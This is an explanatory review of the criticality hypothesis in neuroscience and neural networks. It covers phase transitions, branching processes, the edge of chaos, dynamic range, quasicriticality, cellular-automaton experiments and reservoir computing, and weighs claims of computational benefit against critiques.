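# Criticality in brains and artificial networks: is computation best at a phase boundary, or is the evidence an artefact of measurement?

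## Phase boundaries, criticality and the claims made about them

The criticality hypothesis is that networks which process information work best near a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour, and that brains operate there. In the best-known version, activity soon dies out on one side of the boundary and grows or sustains itself on the other. The vocabulary comes from statistical physics, the study of how large numbers of simple parts behave together. Neuroscientists began to pursue the idea seriously after 2003, and machine-learning researchers have their own version, which concerns the starting values of deep networks (artificial neural networks with many layers). Critics reply that most of the reported signs of criticality also appear in systems that are not critical.

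A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's collective behaviour as some quantity varies. When a magnet is heated slowly, its magnetisation shrinks to zero at a definite temperature and remains zero above it. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies, and magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity whose behaviour changes at the boundary. This transition is continuous because the magnetisation falls to zero without a jump, whereas the density of water drops all at once when it boils. A system is critical when it is at a continuous transition.

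### The branching process

The standard model for networks is the branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson devised in the nineteenth century to study the extinction of family names. One active unit starts a cascade. Each active unit activates a random number of others in the next time step, m on average, and then falls silent. The control parameter is m, called the branching ratio. If the units are neurons, the cascade is called a neuronal avalanche, which is an unbroken run of active time bins with silent bins before and after.

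Suppose every unit has two targets and activates each with probability m/2. A natural order parameter is the probability that a cascade never ends. This probability is zero for m up to 1 and equals 4(m − 1)/m² above 1, which gives about 4% at m = 1.01, 33% at m = 1.1 and 100% at m = 2. The curve has a kink at m = 1 but no jump, so the transition is continuous. Systems with m below 1 are called subcritical, and those with m above 1 are called supercritical.

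The contact process is a close relative of the branching process that accounts for the fact that activity in a real network cannot grow for ever. In this model, which Muñoz (2017) uses as a guiding example in *Colloquium*, active units fall silent at rate 1 and activate silent ones at rate λ. If every unit can reach every other, the active fraction ρ changes at the rate (λ − 1)ρ − λρ². It decays to zero when λ is below 1 and settles at 1 − 1/λ when λ is above 1, so 9% of the units are active at λ = 1.1 and half of them at λ = 2. Near the boundary, gain and loss almost cancel, so a disturbance takes a time proportional to 1/|λ − 1| to fade, which physicists call critical slowing down.

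The same slowing down can be calculated for the branching process. A subcritical cascade starts with one unit, followed by an average of m in the next step, then m², and so on, so its average total size is 1/(1 − m). The average activity left after k steps is m to the power k, an exponential decay with a timescale of −Δt/ln m, where Δt is the length of a step. *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* (Wilting and Priesemann, 2018) sets Δt at 4 milliseconds, roughly the time a spike (a neuron's electrical impulse) takes to affect the next neuron.

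| Branching ratio m | Mean avalanche size | Activity timescale (4 ms steps) | Size at which the power law gives out (two-target case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 38 ms | about 100 |
| 0.98 | 50 | about 200 ms | about 2,500 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 4 s | about 1,000,000 |

Between the last two rows the coupling rises by 2%, while the mean size and the timescale rise twentyfold.

At m = 1 exactly, avalanche sizes follow a power law in which the probability of size s is proportional to s raised to the power −τ, with τ = 3/2. Avalanches of size 100 are then about 32 times rarer than those of size 10, and avalanches of size 1,000 are rarer than those of size 100 by the same factor. Because the ratio depends only on the factor between the sizes, there is no typical avalanche size. This property is called scale invariance, and only power laws have it. Below m = 1, small avalanches still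 follow the power law, but beyond a size of about 1/(1 − m)² in the two-target case, the probability falls exponentially, which is much steeper. A finite network also imposes a cut-off, since an avalanche can hardly spread beyond the units available. Perfect power laws exist only in infinite systems, so any power law measured in a laboratory is an approximation that holds over a limited range.

When units are arranged on a sheet and each activates only its neighbours, the fluctuations of nearby units are correlated. The distance over which this correlation persists is the correlation length. It grows without limit as the system approaches the critical point, even though each unit still activates only its neighbours.

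Avalanche durations at the critical point also follow a power law, with exponent α = 2, and the mean size of avalanches of a given duration grows as the duration raised to the power γ = 2. Together with the size exponent τ = 3/2, these are the mean-field exponents, which apply when each unit in effect responds to the average of all the others and local structure doesn't matter. The three exponents satisfy the crackling relation, (α − 1)/(τ − 1) = γ, which has become a common test of criticality in recordings.

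These three numbers would be the same whether each unit had four targets or a thousand. Physicists call this insensitivity to detail universality, and it is the main reason for hoping that so crude a model could describe a brain. According to Muñoz, all models with a transition into a silent phase share the exponents of the contact process, unless they have extra symmetries or conservation laws. The exponents also depend on the number of spatial dimensions. Because so many mechanisms yield the same values, an experimenter who measures 3/2 and 2 cannot tell which mechanism produced them. A mismatch does not rule out criticality either, since there are other classes of transition. *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks* cites a model of an electronic network made of nanoparticles whose exponents, τ = 2.0, α = 2.3 and γ = 1.3, also fit the crackling relation.

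### Where the idea came from

A magnet can be brought to its critical point by setting the temperature, but nobody sets m in a brain, so the hypothesis needs an explanation of how a network could reach the right value on its own. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed one in 1987 with the sandpile model. Grains fall one by one on a grid. When a site holds too many, it topples and passes grains to its neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains leave the system at the edges. A quiet pile therefore gains sand and an unstable pile loses it, and this feedback brings the pile to the point where avalanches of all sizes occur. A system shows self-organised criticality when its own dynamics drive it to a critical point in this way.

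The sandpile mechanism works exactly only if grains arrive infinitely slowly compared with the avalanches and no sand is lost in the interior. Otherwise the system moves around near the critical point, which is called self-organised quasi-criticality. Neural tissue meets neither condition, because neurons leak charge and input never stops. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (Tian, Tan and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes four cases, according to whether the tuning is external or internal and whether the system reaches the critical point exactly or only approximately. In the approximate cases, the response to a small input peaks at a finite value, whereas at perfect criticality it would be infinite.

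The link with computation came separately, from Christopher Langton's work on cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update by a fixed rule). In 1990 he conjectured that systems best transmit, store and modify information at the transition between order and chaos. John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz brought the two lines of research together in 2003, when they reported avalanches with a size exponent near 3/2 in slices of rat cortex.

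### Several boundaries with one name

Langton's boundary differs from the one between dying and growing activity, but the literature often treats them as the same. *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, for example, uses "edge of chaos" and "critical point" as names for the same regime. At least four different boundaries are called criticality, and they require different measurements.

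Avalanche criticality is the boundary of the branching process and is measured by how activity spreads. The edge of chaos is measured by whether small differences in a network's state grow or shrink. When a network is run twice from almost identical starting states, the two runs converge in the orderly phase and separate in the chaotic phase. The Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate of separation, is negative in the orderly phase, positive in the chaotic phase and zero at the edge.

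Kanders and Stoop (2016), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, tested whether these two boundaries coincide. They simulated 128 spiking neurons and strengthened all the connections until the avalanches passed from subcritical through critical to supercritical. In the critical network, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws and the exponents fitted the crackling relation. But the largest Lyapunov exponent was positive in all three networks, at 17.8 per second in the subcritical and critical ones and 16.4 in the supercritical one, so the avalanche boundary lay well inside the chaotic phase. Kanders and Stoop traced the chaos to the one neuron that fired spontaneously, which was chaotic even in isolation. The network's small size and its unusual neuron are fair objections, but one counterexample is enough to show that the boundaries need not coincide. The earlier models in which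 they did coincide used units that, unlike real neurons, had no dynamics of their own.

A third meaning of criticality applies to probability models fitted to data. Researchers record which neurons are active together, ignore the order in time, and fit a model that reproduces the average activity and the pairwise correlations. The model has the same mathematical form as a model of a magnet, so they can give it an artificial temperature and test whether the value that corresponds to the real data lies near a phase transition. Thierry Mora and William Bialek set out this approach in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) and distinguished it from dynamical criticality. Yu, Yang and colleagues, in *Universal organization of resting brain activity at the thermodynamic critical point* (2013), found both neuronal avalanches and a phase transition near the temperature that corresponds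 to the data in recordings from resting monkeys and humans. Finding both in the same data does not show that they are the same property, because a shared cause could produce both.

In deep networks, signals travel through layers. If each layer multiplies a small signal by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after a hundred layers; if each multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. A branching process follows the same arithmetic, but it counts active units, whereas here the quantity that shrinks or grows is a number passing through the units. For the difference between two inputs, the boundary between shrinking and growing closely resembles the edge of chaos, with layers in place of time steps. Engineers can also start the network at this boundary, so how it got there needs no explanation.

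*Neural criticality from effective latent variables* states that the relation between the kinds of criticality reported in neural networks is unknown. A result about one boundary therefore applies to another only where someone has shown the connection for the system being studied.

### What a system must do to count as critical

Woodrow Shew, a physicist at the University of Arkansas and a leading proponent of the hypothesis, gave two conditions for criticality in an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*. The dynamics must be scale-invariant, and the system must lie at a boundary in its phase diagram, which shows how the system behaves at different parameter values. Shew holds that each condition is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

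Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, stress that criticality implies scale invariance but not the reverse, and they propose that slow resources in neural tissue can generate power laws with no critical point nearby. A simpler example is the random walk, a path that steps up or down at the toss of a coin, which Muñoz lists among the mechanisms other than criticality that yield power laws. The times between returns to the starting level follow a power law with exponent 3/2, and the areas under the excursions follow one with exponent 4/3.

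So the two camps agree on the definition but disagree about whether anyone has shown that the brain meets the second condition, which is much harder to check than the first. A recording alone can show scale invariance, but finding a boundary requires varying a control parameter or trusting a model to stand in for the experiment, and it is uncertain what the control parameter is in the brain. The most popular candidate, according to *Does the brain’s E:I balance really shape long-range temporal correlations?*, is the ratio of excitation (neural signals that promote firing) to inhibition (signals that suppress it).

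### Three claims

The hypothesis contains three separate claims, and much of the dispute comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

1. Brains, or successful artificial networks, are near a phase boundary.
2. Being near that boundary is good for computation.
3. The systems are near the boundary because it is good for computation.

Avalanche recordings can help show where a brain operates relative to a phase boundary, but not whether it benefits from operating there. A simulated network whose accuracy peaks at the boundary is evidence of a benefit, though it leaves open where real brains operate. Even if both kinds of evidence were secure, the claim that brains operate near the boundary because it improves computation would need a separate argument to exclude a simpler explanation. As *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* points out, a network tuned differently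 falls silent or becomes epileptic, and neither condition seems likely to support perception or thought. Any working brain would then have to lie between these extremes, whether or not the boundary offers a computational benefit.

Hengen and Shew nevertheless defend all three claims. Their review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, starts from selective pressure to optimise computation and presents criticality as the optimum around which healthy brains tune themselves. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, calls it "the optimal computational state of the brain" in WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*. A set-point is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, as body temperature returns to normal, so part of the causal claim is testable. A return to criticality would not establish the rest of that claim, because a brain might regulate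 its firing rate or its stability for other reasons and end up near the boundary as a by-product.

The case for criticality is stronger in the inner ear than in the cortex. The ear's sensory hair cells oscillate by themselves at some calcium concentrations and not at others. Muñoz reports evidence that the ear regulates the concentration to keep the cells very close to this transition, where theory predicts that they are highly sensitive to faint sounds. The control parameter, its regulation and the benefit are therefore all known for the ear, but no one has established all three for the cortex.

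### Distance from the boundary

Early studies mostly asked whether the brain is critical. Strictly speaking, it is not, because brains are finite and receive constant input, and a finite, driven system has no exact critical point. A better question is how far the brain is from criticality, which Shew compares to asking how far one is from New York City rather than whether one is in it. Shew adds that the benefits of criticality fade gradually as a system moves away from the critical point, so a system close to it keeps most of them.

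Shew also objects to the word "point", arguing that a brain has thousands of parameters and that the critical states fill a large volume of the parameter space. The branching process also has many critical states, but they don't fill a volume. If each unit has k targets and activates each with probability p, then m = kp, and every combination with kp = 1 is critical. These combinations form a curve, which has no area, so a network with k and p chosen at random would miss it. The critical region has volume only if it includes states near the curve, and its size then depends on how near they must be.

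Small differences in a network's distance from criticality have large effects. Wilting and Priesemann simulated networks of 10,000 neurons, all matched to the same average firing rate of 7.25 spikes per second. With m = 0, where no spike triggers another, the networks needed 290 spikes of outside input in every 4-millisecond step to keep up this rate. With m = 0.98 they needed 5.8, and with m = 0.9999 only 0.029, or one spike in about 34 steps. An extra spike sets off a cascade of 50 spikes on average at m = 0.98 and 10,000 at m = 0.9999. Both networks would ordinarily be called "near-critical", but a disturbance fades within a second in the first and lasts for most of a minute or longer in the second.

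Distance from criticality is hard to measure. The obvious method is to divide the activity in each time bin by the activity in the bin before and check whether the ratio stays close to 1. But in any network with steady input, the average activity neither grows nor shrinks, whatever the value of m, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence of criticality. Du, Liardi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality*, found that in a spiking network and in a model of the whole human brain, the ratio spent the least time near 1 when the system was critical, because fluctuations are largest there. They propose measuring how sharply the statistics of the activity respond to small changes in the ratio. Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*, propose another method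 that needs only a single recorded signal.

A distance also has to be measured from a particular boundary. A value of 0.02 for 1 − m is a distance from the avalanche boundary of a branching process, and converting it into a Lyapunov exponent or an artificial temperature requires a further model. If Sipling and colleagues are right that the power laws belong to a broad phase of their own, a method that assumes a nearby critical point could return a small distance to a boundary that does not exist.

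## What mathematical models say is best at a critical point

Most reasons to expect a critical network to compute well come from mathematical models. Theorists choose a quantity, such as sensitivity or memory, and calculate how it varies with the control parameter. The clearest result concerns dynamic range, the span of input strengths that can be told apart by looking at a network's response.

### Dynamic range

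Light, sound and odour concentration vary by many orders of magnitude, yet a single sensory cell covers only a small part of that range. Kinouchi and Copelli (2006), in *Optimal Dynamical Range of Excitable Networks at Criticality*, showed that many such cells can cover a wider range when coupled together. In their model, a unit rests until outside input or an active neighbour activates it. It stays active for one time step of a millisecond, passes through several refractory steps in which nothing can activate it, and returns to rest. Outside input reaches each unit at random times, at a rate r that represents the strength of the stimulus. Each active unit activates m others on average, as in the branching process.

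Let F be the average fraction of units that are active. It rises from F₀ without input to a ceiling under overwhelming input. Kinouchi and Copelli discard the lowest and highest tenths of this response range, where inputs are hard to distinguish from silence or from saturation. If r₀.₁ and r₀.₉ are the inputs that produce 10% and 90% of the range, the dynamic range in decibels is

Δ = 10 log₁₀(r₀.₉ / r₀.₁),

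so every 10 decibels stand for a tenfold span of inputs.

With n states per unit (resting, active and n − 2 refractory) and K neighbours, a fraction 1 − (n − 1)F of the units is at rest and available. A resting unit escapes activation only if no neighbour and no outside input reaches it. In the steady state, therefore,

F = [1 − (n − 1)F] × [1 − (1 − mF/K)^K e^(−r)].

When r and F are small and m is near 1, this reduces to

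(1 − m)F + CF² = r, with C = (n − 1) + (K − 1)/2K.

The squared term reflects crowding, since cascades run into refractory units and one another. Below the critical point, when inputs are weak, F is so small that the squared term hardly matters, so F ≈ r/(1 − m). The response is linear, and each outside activation sets off a cascade of average size 1/(1 − m). At m = 1 the linear term vanishes and F ≈ √(r/C). An input 100 times weaker then produces a response only 10 times weaker, so faint inputs remain detectable. Above the critical point the network is active without any input, at a level of about (m − 1)/C, and this activity masks faint inputs.

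Take n = 5 and K = 10, so that C = 4.45 and the ceiling of F is 1/5. At the critical point, 10% of the range is F = 0.02, and the square-root formula puts the required input at 4.45 × 0.02² = 0.0018 per millisecond, or 1.8 events per second. The full equation gives 2.0. Uncoupled units need 22 events per second for the same response. The full equation yields these values:

| Branching ratio m | Input for 10% response (per second) | Input for 90% response (per second) | Dynamic range |
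|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncoupled) | 22 | 1,030 | 16.7 dB |
| 0.5 | 12 | 939 | 18.9 dB |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 866 | 23.4 dB |
| 1 | 2.0 | 848 | 26.4 dB |
| 1.1 | 4.1 | 905 | 23.4 dB |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 959 | 21.9 dB |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the faint end of the stimulus range. A network with m = 0.9 keeps more than two thirds of the gain over uncoupled units, which supports Shew's point that the benefits fade gradually away from the critical point.

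The location of the peak doesn't depend on K or n, but its height depends on how Δ is defined. Kinouchi and Copelli acknowledge that the 10% cut-off is a convention. Lowering it to 1% increases the critical network's advantage over uncoupled units from about 10 to about 20 decibels. Because F is a long-run average over a very large network, Δ doesn't reflect how much the response varies between presentations of the same stimulus.

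In *Predicting criticality and dynamic range in complex networks*, Larremore, Shew and colleagues (2010) studied the same model on networks in which some units have far more connections than others. In these networks, an average branching ratio of 1 no longer marks the boundary, and the maximum dynamic range is lower than in homogeneous networks.

### Sensitivity and memory

Physicists measure sensitivity by susceptibility, the extra response per unit of extra input. For a weak stimulus arriving in a silent network, susceptibility equals the average cascade size. It becomes infinite at the critical point, but only if the network is infinitely large and receives no other input.

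The activity that a stimulus leaves behind fades most slowly at m = 1. This could help a network remember the stimulus, but only if the remaining activity lets one identify which stimulus it was. Theorists have studied that question mostly at the other boundary, the edge of chaos, in networks whose units have continuous activity levels and random excitatory and inhibitory connections. Without input, such a network settles into silence when the coupling strength g is below 1 and becomes chaotic when g is above 1.

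In 2011 Toyoizumi and Abbott calculated how well a weighted sum of a few units' activities could recover a weak input to such a network. Gains and integration times were large at the edge and fell off on both sides, but for units that saturate symmetrically at high and low activity, they fell much more slowly on the chaotic side. A network that cannot be tuned precisely would thus perform better slightly on the chaotic side than slightly on the ordered side, which is the opposite of the usual advice to stay slightly subcritical. The result applies to weak inputs and to readouts that sample few of the units.

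Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, extended this approach to networks under a continuous, fluctuating input. The input suppresses chaos, in one example moving its onset from g = 1 to g = 1.48. It also separates the onset of local instability from the onset of chaos. As g rises, the network first becomes locally unstable, meaning that at any moment some small disturbances grow. Chaos starts only at a larger g, because until then the directions of growth change too quickly for any disturbance to grow for long.

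Schuecker and colleagues then asked how well a readout could reconstruct earlier input. Memory due to the connections, excluding each unit's own brief persistence, was greatest between the two boundaries. There, local instability amplifies the signal, while long-term stability keeps small differences from swamping it. Recent inputs were easiest to recover near the onset of local instability and older ones near the onset of chaos, so the best coupling depends on the age of the input, even for a single quantity in a single model.

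### Information and variety

Mutual information measures how many bits an observer learns about a stimulus from the response. It equals the variety of the responses minus the variety that remains when the stimulus is known. A strongly subcritical network gives nearly the same response, silence, to every stimulus. A strongly supercritical network's responses vary widely, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Mutual information is low in both cases, so we should expect a peak somewhere between them. The important question is whether that peak falls at the phase boundary.

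Williams-García, Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Quasi-Critical Brain Dynamics on a Non-Equilibrium Widom Line*, tested this in a branching model with 64 units. They imposed activity patterns on a few units and recorded the activity of an equal number of others 60 to 120 steps later. Susceptibility peaked at a branching parameter of about 1.22, above 1 in such a small network. Mutual information between the two groups peaked closer to that value as the groups grew from four units to eight, and a fitted curve put the final gap at 0.026. They expect the two peaks to coincide in an infinite network, though results from groups of no more than eight units are weak support for that extrapolation.

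Other results depend on similar choices. *Neutral stability, rate propagation, and critical branching in feedforward networks* (2012) reports that mutual information was highest at critical branching in simulations with a low firing threshold. *Optimal Channel Efficiency in a Sensory Network* (2012) finds that the entropy of avalanche durations (a measure of how varied they are) peaks together with the dynamic range in Kinouchi and Copelli's model. This held for random networks and the other network structures tested. More varied durations give a network more possible signals, but the entropy doesn't show that different stimuli produce different durations.

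Clayton Haldeman and John Beggs reported in 2005 that critical branching maximises the number of metastable states, which are distinct activity patterns that a network tends to return to and that might serve as memories. In a subcritical network most cascades end before they form a pattern, and in a strongly supercritical one they tend to spread to the same units every time. Plenz, in *Comment on "Critical branching captures activity in living neural networks and maximizes the number ..."*, compared seven critical cultures with five drug-treated cultures whose branching ratio averaged 0.65. The critical cultures had 6.5 families of recurring avalanches on average and the treated ones 8.0, a difference well within chance. Twelve cultures are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result does not support the prediction. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* also treats the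 link between criticality and a wider choice of codes as speculation that needs more detailed analysis.

### Critical points in systems with few variables

Strictly speaking, phase transitions require infinitely many units, but many influential models in neuroscience have only one or a few variables. These models have bifurcations, parameter values at which the number or stability of their steady states changes. *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle* (Fosque, Shew and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition of criticality that also covers these models. Under this definition, a system is critical if it sits at a bifurcation and some property of its activity over time, such as its recovery from a disturbance or the sizes of its fluctuations, follows a power law.

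The boundary of the contact process is a transcritical bifurcation. Exactly at the bifurcation, the activity x obeys dx/dt = −cx², so after a disturbance it decays as 1/(ct). Falling from 1 to 1/2 takes a time 1/c, and each further halving takes twice as long as the one before. Away from the bifurcation, the decay becomes exponential and every halving takes the same time. At a pitchfork bifurcation, where one steady state splits into two, the restoring term is cubic and x decays as 1/√t.

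Noise is another source of power laws. Close to a bifurcation, the pull back to the steady state is so weak that small fluctuations behave like a random walk. Purely linear systems have only this random-walk form of criticality, while nonlinear systems also have a second form. Because small fluctuations look much the same at every bifurcation, Fosque and colleagues propose stimulating neural tissue with strong pulses and measuring the recovery. The recovery should follow a power law with exponent 1 at a transcritical bifurcation and 1/2 at a pitchfork, and they state that nobody has directly tested this.

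They also gave simulated systems a brief pulse and measured how much information the later state carried about the pulse's size. This mutual information rose as each of four systems approached its boundary: a supercritical pitchfork (one whose new steady states are stable), a transcritical bifurcation, a saddle-node bifurcation (where a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish) and a linear system. The linear system kept the information longest. In the transcritical and saddle-node cases, the simulations kept x positive to prevent runaway activity, so the result applies to the stable side of those boundaries.

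This definition is wider than the one in statistical physics because it includes saddle-node bifurcations, where the system can jump to a distant state as it would at a discontinuous transition. Fosque and colleagues exclude such cases on biological grounds rather than by definition. They also present criticality as a universal principle because every type of network model they reviewed contains a critical bifurcation. That is weak evidence about where brains operate, because the contact process has a critical point whatever the value of λ, and a model may describe the brain well with its parameters set far from the bifurcation.

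### What the same properties cost

A network that amplifies faint signals amplifies noise as well. The linear system shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose its activity returns to rest at a rate a, while noise of strength D pushes it about. Once it has settled, its fluctuations have variance D/a, which grows without limit as a approaches zero, the critical value. A pulse of size s has shrunk to s·e^(−aT) after a time T, so the ratio of signal power to noise power is

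(s²a/D) e^(−2aT).

This ratio is zero at the critical point and greatest at a = 1/(2T). If a readout uses only the system's state ten seconds after a pulse, it recovers the pulse best when activity fades over 20 seconds. For a delay of one second, the best fading time is two seconds. In the simulations of Fosque and colleagues, the fluctuations had only 100 seconds to build up before each pulse, which kept their spread finite. Even so, the purely linear system responded very differently to identical pulses because it started from a different state each time, and they consider it unlikely to be the sole basis for neural computation.

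Random networks have a similar trade-off. Stronger coupling carries a signal further but also raises the activity that the network generates by itself, and Schuecker and colleagues found that this internal noise eventually limits memory. *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* notes that circuits which add up their inputs over time also add up noise, so their stored value wanders randomly. It also notes that in a chaotic circuit, even a tiny initial difference can change the response unpredictably.

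A network with a longer memory also recovers more slowly from each stimulus. At m = 0.999 the trace of one stimulus lasts for seconds, and any stimulus that arrives in the meantime adds to it. That may suit a circuit that accumulates evidence, but it would blur together the images that reach a visual system several times a second.

Operating near the boundary also risks crossing it, because in living tissue the control parameter fluctuates as synapses (the connections between neurons) and chemical conditions change. A small overshoot changes activity only slightly at a transcritical bifurcation with positive activity or at a supercritical pitchfork, but at a saddle-node or subcritical bifurcation it can move the system to a distant state or, in the simplest equations, to infinity. Staying a little below the critical point reduces this risk but loses some sensitivity.

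### Constant input

According to *Evidence for Quasicritical Brain Dynamics* (Fosque, Williams-García and colleagues, 2021), a cubic millimetre of cortex receives roughly 100,000 synaptic inputs every second, even during sleep. In the equation for Kinouchi and Copelli's model, any such input (r above zero) keeps F above zero for every value of m and turns the kink at m = 1 into a smooth bend. Sensitivity still peaks there, but at a finite height of 1/(2√(Cr)). With C = 4.45, the peak is 75 times the sensitivity of an uncoupled unit if each unit receives one background event every 100 seconds, and 7.5 times if it receives one every second.

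Williams-García and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that the brain is critical and proposed that it is quasicritical instead. For each level of input, susceptibility peaks at a particular coupling. Together these peaks form what they call a Widom line, after a similar line in the physics of fluids. They propose that a healthy cortex stays near this line and would reach a true critical point only in the limit of no input, which it cannot attain.

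In simulations of 128 units, as the probability of spontaneous activation rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per step, the branching parameter at which susceptibility peaked fell from 1.17 to 1.10, and the peak became lower and flatter. The fitted exponent for avalanche sizes also fell, from 1.69 to 1.57, but the exponents still approximately satisfied the crackling relation. Quasicriticality can therefore accommodate exponents that differ between animals or from hour to hour, which makes it hard to refute with exponents alone. A more specific prediction is that stronger input should lower both the peak susceptibility and the branching ratio at which it occurs.

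Input also separates signs of criticality that coincide without it. *Criticality in spreading processes without time-scale separation and the critical brain hypothesis* (2019) distinguishes the couplings at which susceptibility peaks, the measured branching ratio equals 1, and the average size of connected clusters of activity diverges. These three couplings shift at different rates as input increases from zero. For weak input, the first shifts in proportion to the input and the second in proportion to the input's square root. A network that receives input can therefore be exactly at one of these couplings and measurably away from the others.

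### Uneven structure

Real networks are also uneven, which can stretch a critical point into a range of couplings that physicists call a Griffiths phase. Suppose a network is subcritical as a whole but contains a few densely connected groups that would be supercritical on their own. Activity dies out quickly in most places but lingers in these groups. The probability of a group of size z falls exponentially with size, as e^(−bz), while the time activity survives in it grows exponentially, as e^(az). Activity lasting beyond a time t therefore requires a group larger than about (ln t)/a, and the probability of such a group is proportional to t^(−b/a). This power law holds throughout the range, with an exponent that varies with the coupling because a does.

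Moretti and Muñoz (2013), in *Griffiths phases and the stretching of criticality in brain networks*, found a Griffiths phase in simulated networks built from modules within modules, which roughly resemble the cortex. In a network of 16,384 units, avalanche sizes followed power laws at all spreading rates from 2.60 up to the usual critical point at 2.79. Throughout this range, susceptibility grew with network size, and dynamic range was large instead of peaking sharply. They also ran a variant of the model, in which an active unit tries to activate all its neighbours at once, on a map of the connections between 998 human brain areas. In this version, at spreading rates from 0.016 up to the critical point at about 0.020, avalanche sizes followed power laws with a cut-off.

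If brains are built this way, they could have much of the sensitivity attributed to criticality without precise tuning. This requires that the number of units within reach grow only as a power of the number of steps taken. *The topology of large Open Connectome networks for the human brain* (2015) explains that with enough long-range shortcuts, this number grows exponentially, no group remains isolated, and the Griffiths phase disappears. We cannot tell from a map of 998 areas whether the cortex meets the condition at the level of single neurons. A Griffiths phase is also not critical in the strict sense, because most of it lies away from the transition and its exponents are not universal.

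### What an optimum in a model establishes

Tian and colleagues warn that researchers often misunderstand the functional benefits of criticality or generalise them too far. The derivations above are sound, but each finds the optimum of one quantity under stated assumptions. Kinouchi and Copelli calculate that their network can detect the widest range of inputs at m = 1. An animal that must distinguish two similar strong odours gains little from that range, and one that must follow a rapidly changing odour needs a network that forgets quickly. Even in the linear system, where the quantity is always the accuracy of a remembered pulse, the best distance from the boundary changes tenfold when the delay changes from one second to ten. Each task combines several such demands and weights them differently, so researchers have to find its optimum by varying the distance from the boundary and measuring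 performance on that task.

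## Simulated networks tested on tasks at different distances from the boundary

In a simulation, researchers can set a system's distance from a phase boundary, give it a task and measure how well it performs. The earliest such experiments used cellular automata and led to a dispute over whether evolution drives computing systems to the edge of chaos.

### Cellular automata

In a cellular automaton, a rule table lists a cell's next state for every combination of its own state and its neighbours' states. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, chose one state as "quiescent" and defined a control parameter, λ, as the fraction of table entries that lead to any other state. At λ = 0 all activity stops after one step. As λ rises, the typical behaviour changes from static or repeating patterns to chaos.

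Langton ran rings of 128 four-state cells and timed how long their activity took to settle. It took 7 to 10 steps at λ = 0.20, about 60 at 0.40, almost 1,000 at 0.45 and about 12,000 at 0.50. Beyond that the activity was chaotic, and it reached its typical chaotic form sooner as λ rose, within about ten steps at 0.65. Near the transition, some patterns travelled along the ring and collided with stationary ones. Langton argued that such patterns could serve as signals and memory, which any computation needs. He inferred this from the look and statistics of the activity, and did not give the automata a problem to solve.

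Norman Packard had already tried the idea on a task in 1988. He used rings of two-state cells. Each cell's next state depended on seven cells, so a rule table had 128 entries. The task was to turn every cell to 1 if most cells started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. This is difficult because no cell has access to the whole ring. A genetic algorithm kept the best rules in each generation and replaced the others with recombined and mutated copies of the best. For these automata, λ is the fraction of 1s in the table, and Packard placed the transitions to chaos at about 0.25 and 0.80. After 100 generations the rules had clustered near λ values of 0.24 and 0.83, and he concluded that evolution selects rules near the edge of chaos.

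Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, could not reproduce this. They ran a similar algorithm 30 times with 100 rules, scoring each rule on 300 starting patterns of 149 cells. After 100 generations, the rules had clustered around λ = 0.43 and 0.57, and none were left near either transition.

Mitchell and colleagues had reason to expect values near 1/2, because swapping all the 0s and 1s in a starting pattern should also swap the answer. A good rule therefore needs about as many 1s as 0s in its table. A rule with too few 1s will remove them from some patterns where 1s are the majority. The best rule they tested, which other researchers had designed by hand, has λ exactly 1/2 and scored 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

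The population also drifted to λ = 1/2 by chance, within about ten generations, when Mitchell and colleagues switched selection off, because about 95% of all possible 128-entry tables have λ between 0.41 and 0.59. The two peaks on either side of 1/2 appeared because some evolved rules specialised in enlarging blocks of 1s and others in enlarging blocks of 0s.

The reason Packard got a different result remains unknown. Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of his settings, and adding a similar mechanism to keep the population diverse made no difference. Their experiment removes the best early evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos, but it is weaker evidence on whether the dynamics of good rules are themselves near a boundary. The hand-designed rule has a λ at which random rules are most chaotic, yet its own behaviour is not chaotic. Langton had warned that λ is a poor guide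 for small tables and used tables of at least 1,024 entries. In a shorter paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that no quantity calculated from the rule alone can adequately describe a system's behaviour. A better test has to measure the dynamics of the particular system that performs the task.

### Reservoir computing

Reservoir computing makes such tests easier because training does not change the network's distance from the boundary. A reservoir is a recurrent network, one whose units feed back on one another, with fixed and usually random connections. An input signal drives the reservoir, and researchers train only a readout, usually a weighted sum of the units' activities, to produce the desired output.

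In *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004) studied random networks of units that are either on or off. They calculated where the transition to chaos lies under a changing input and concluded that only networks near this transition can perform complex computations on time series.

A companion paper extended the analysis to networks with more varied connections. Suppose each unit receives connections from K others, and a change in one of these inputs changes the unit's own state with probability P. If one unit's state differs between two runs, this produces KP differences in the next step, on average. Differences die out if KP is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. This is the branching-process condition applied to differences between runs instead of to activity.

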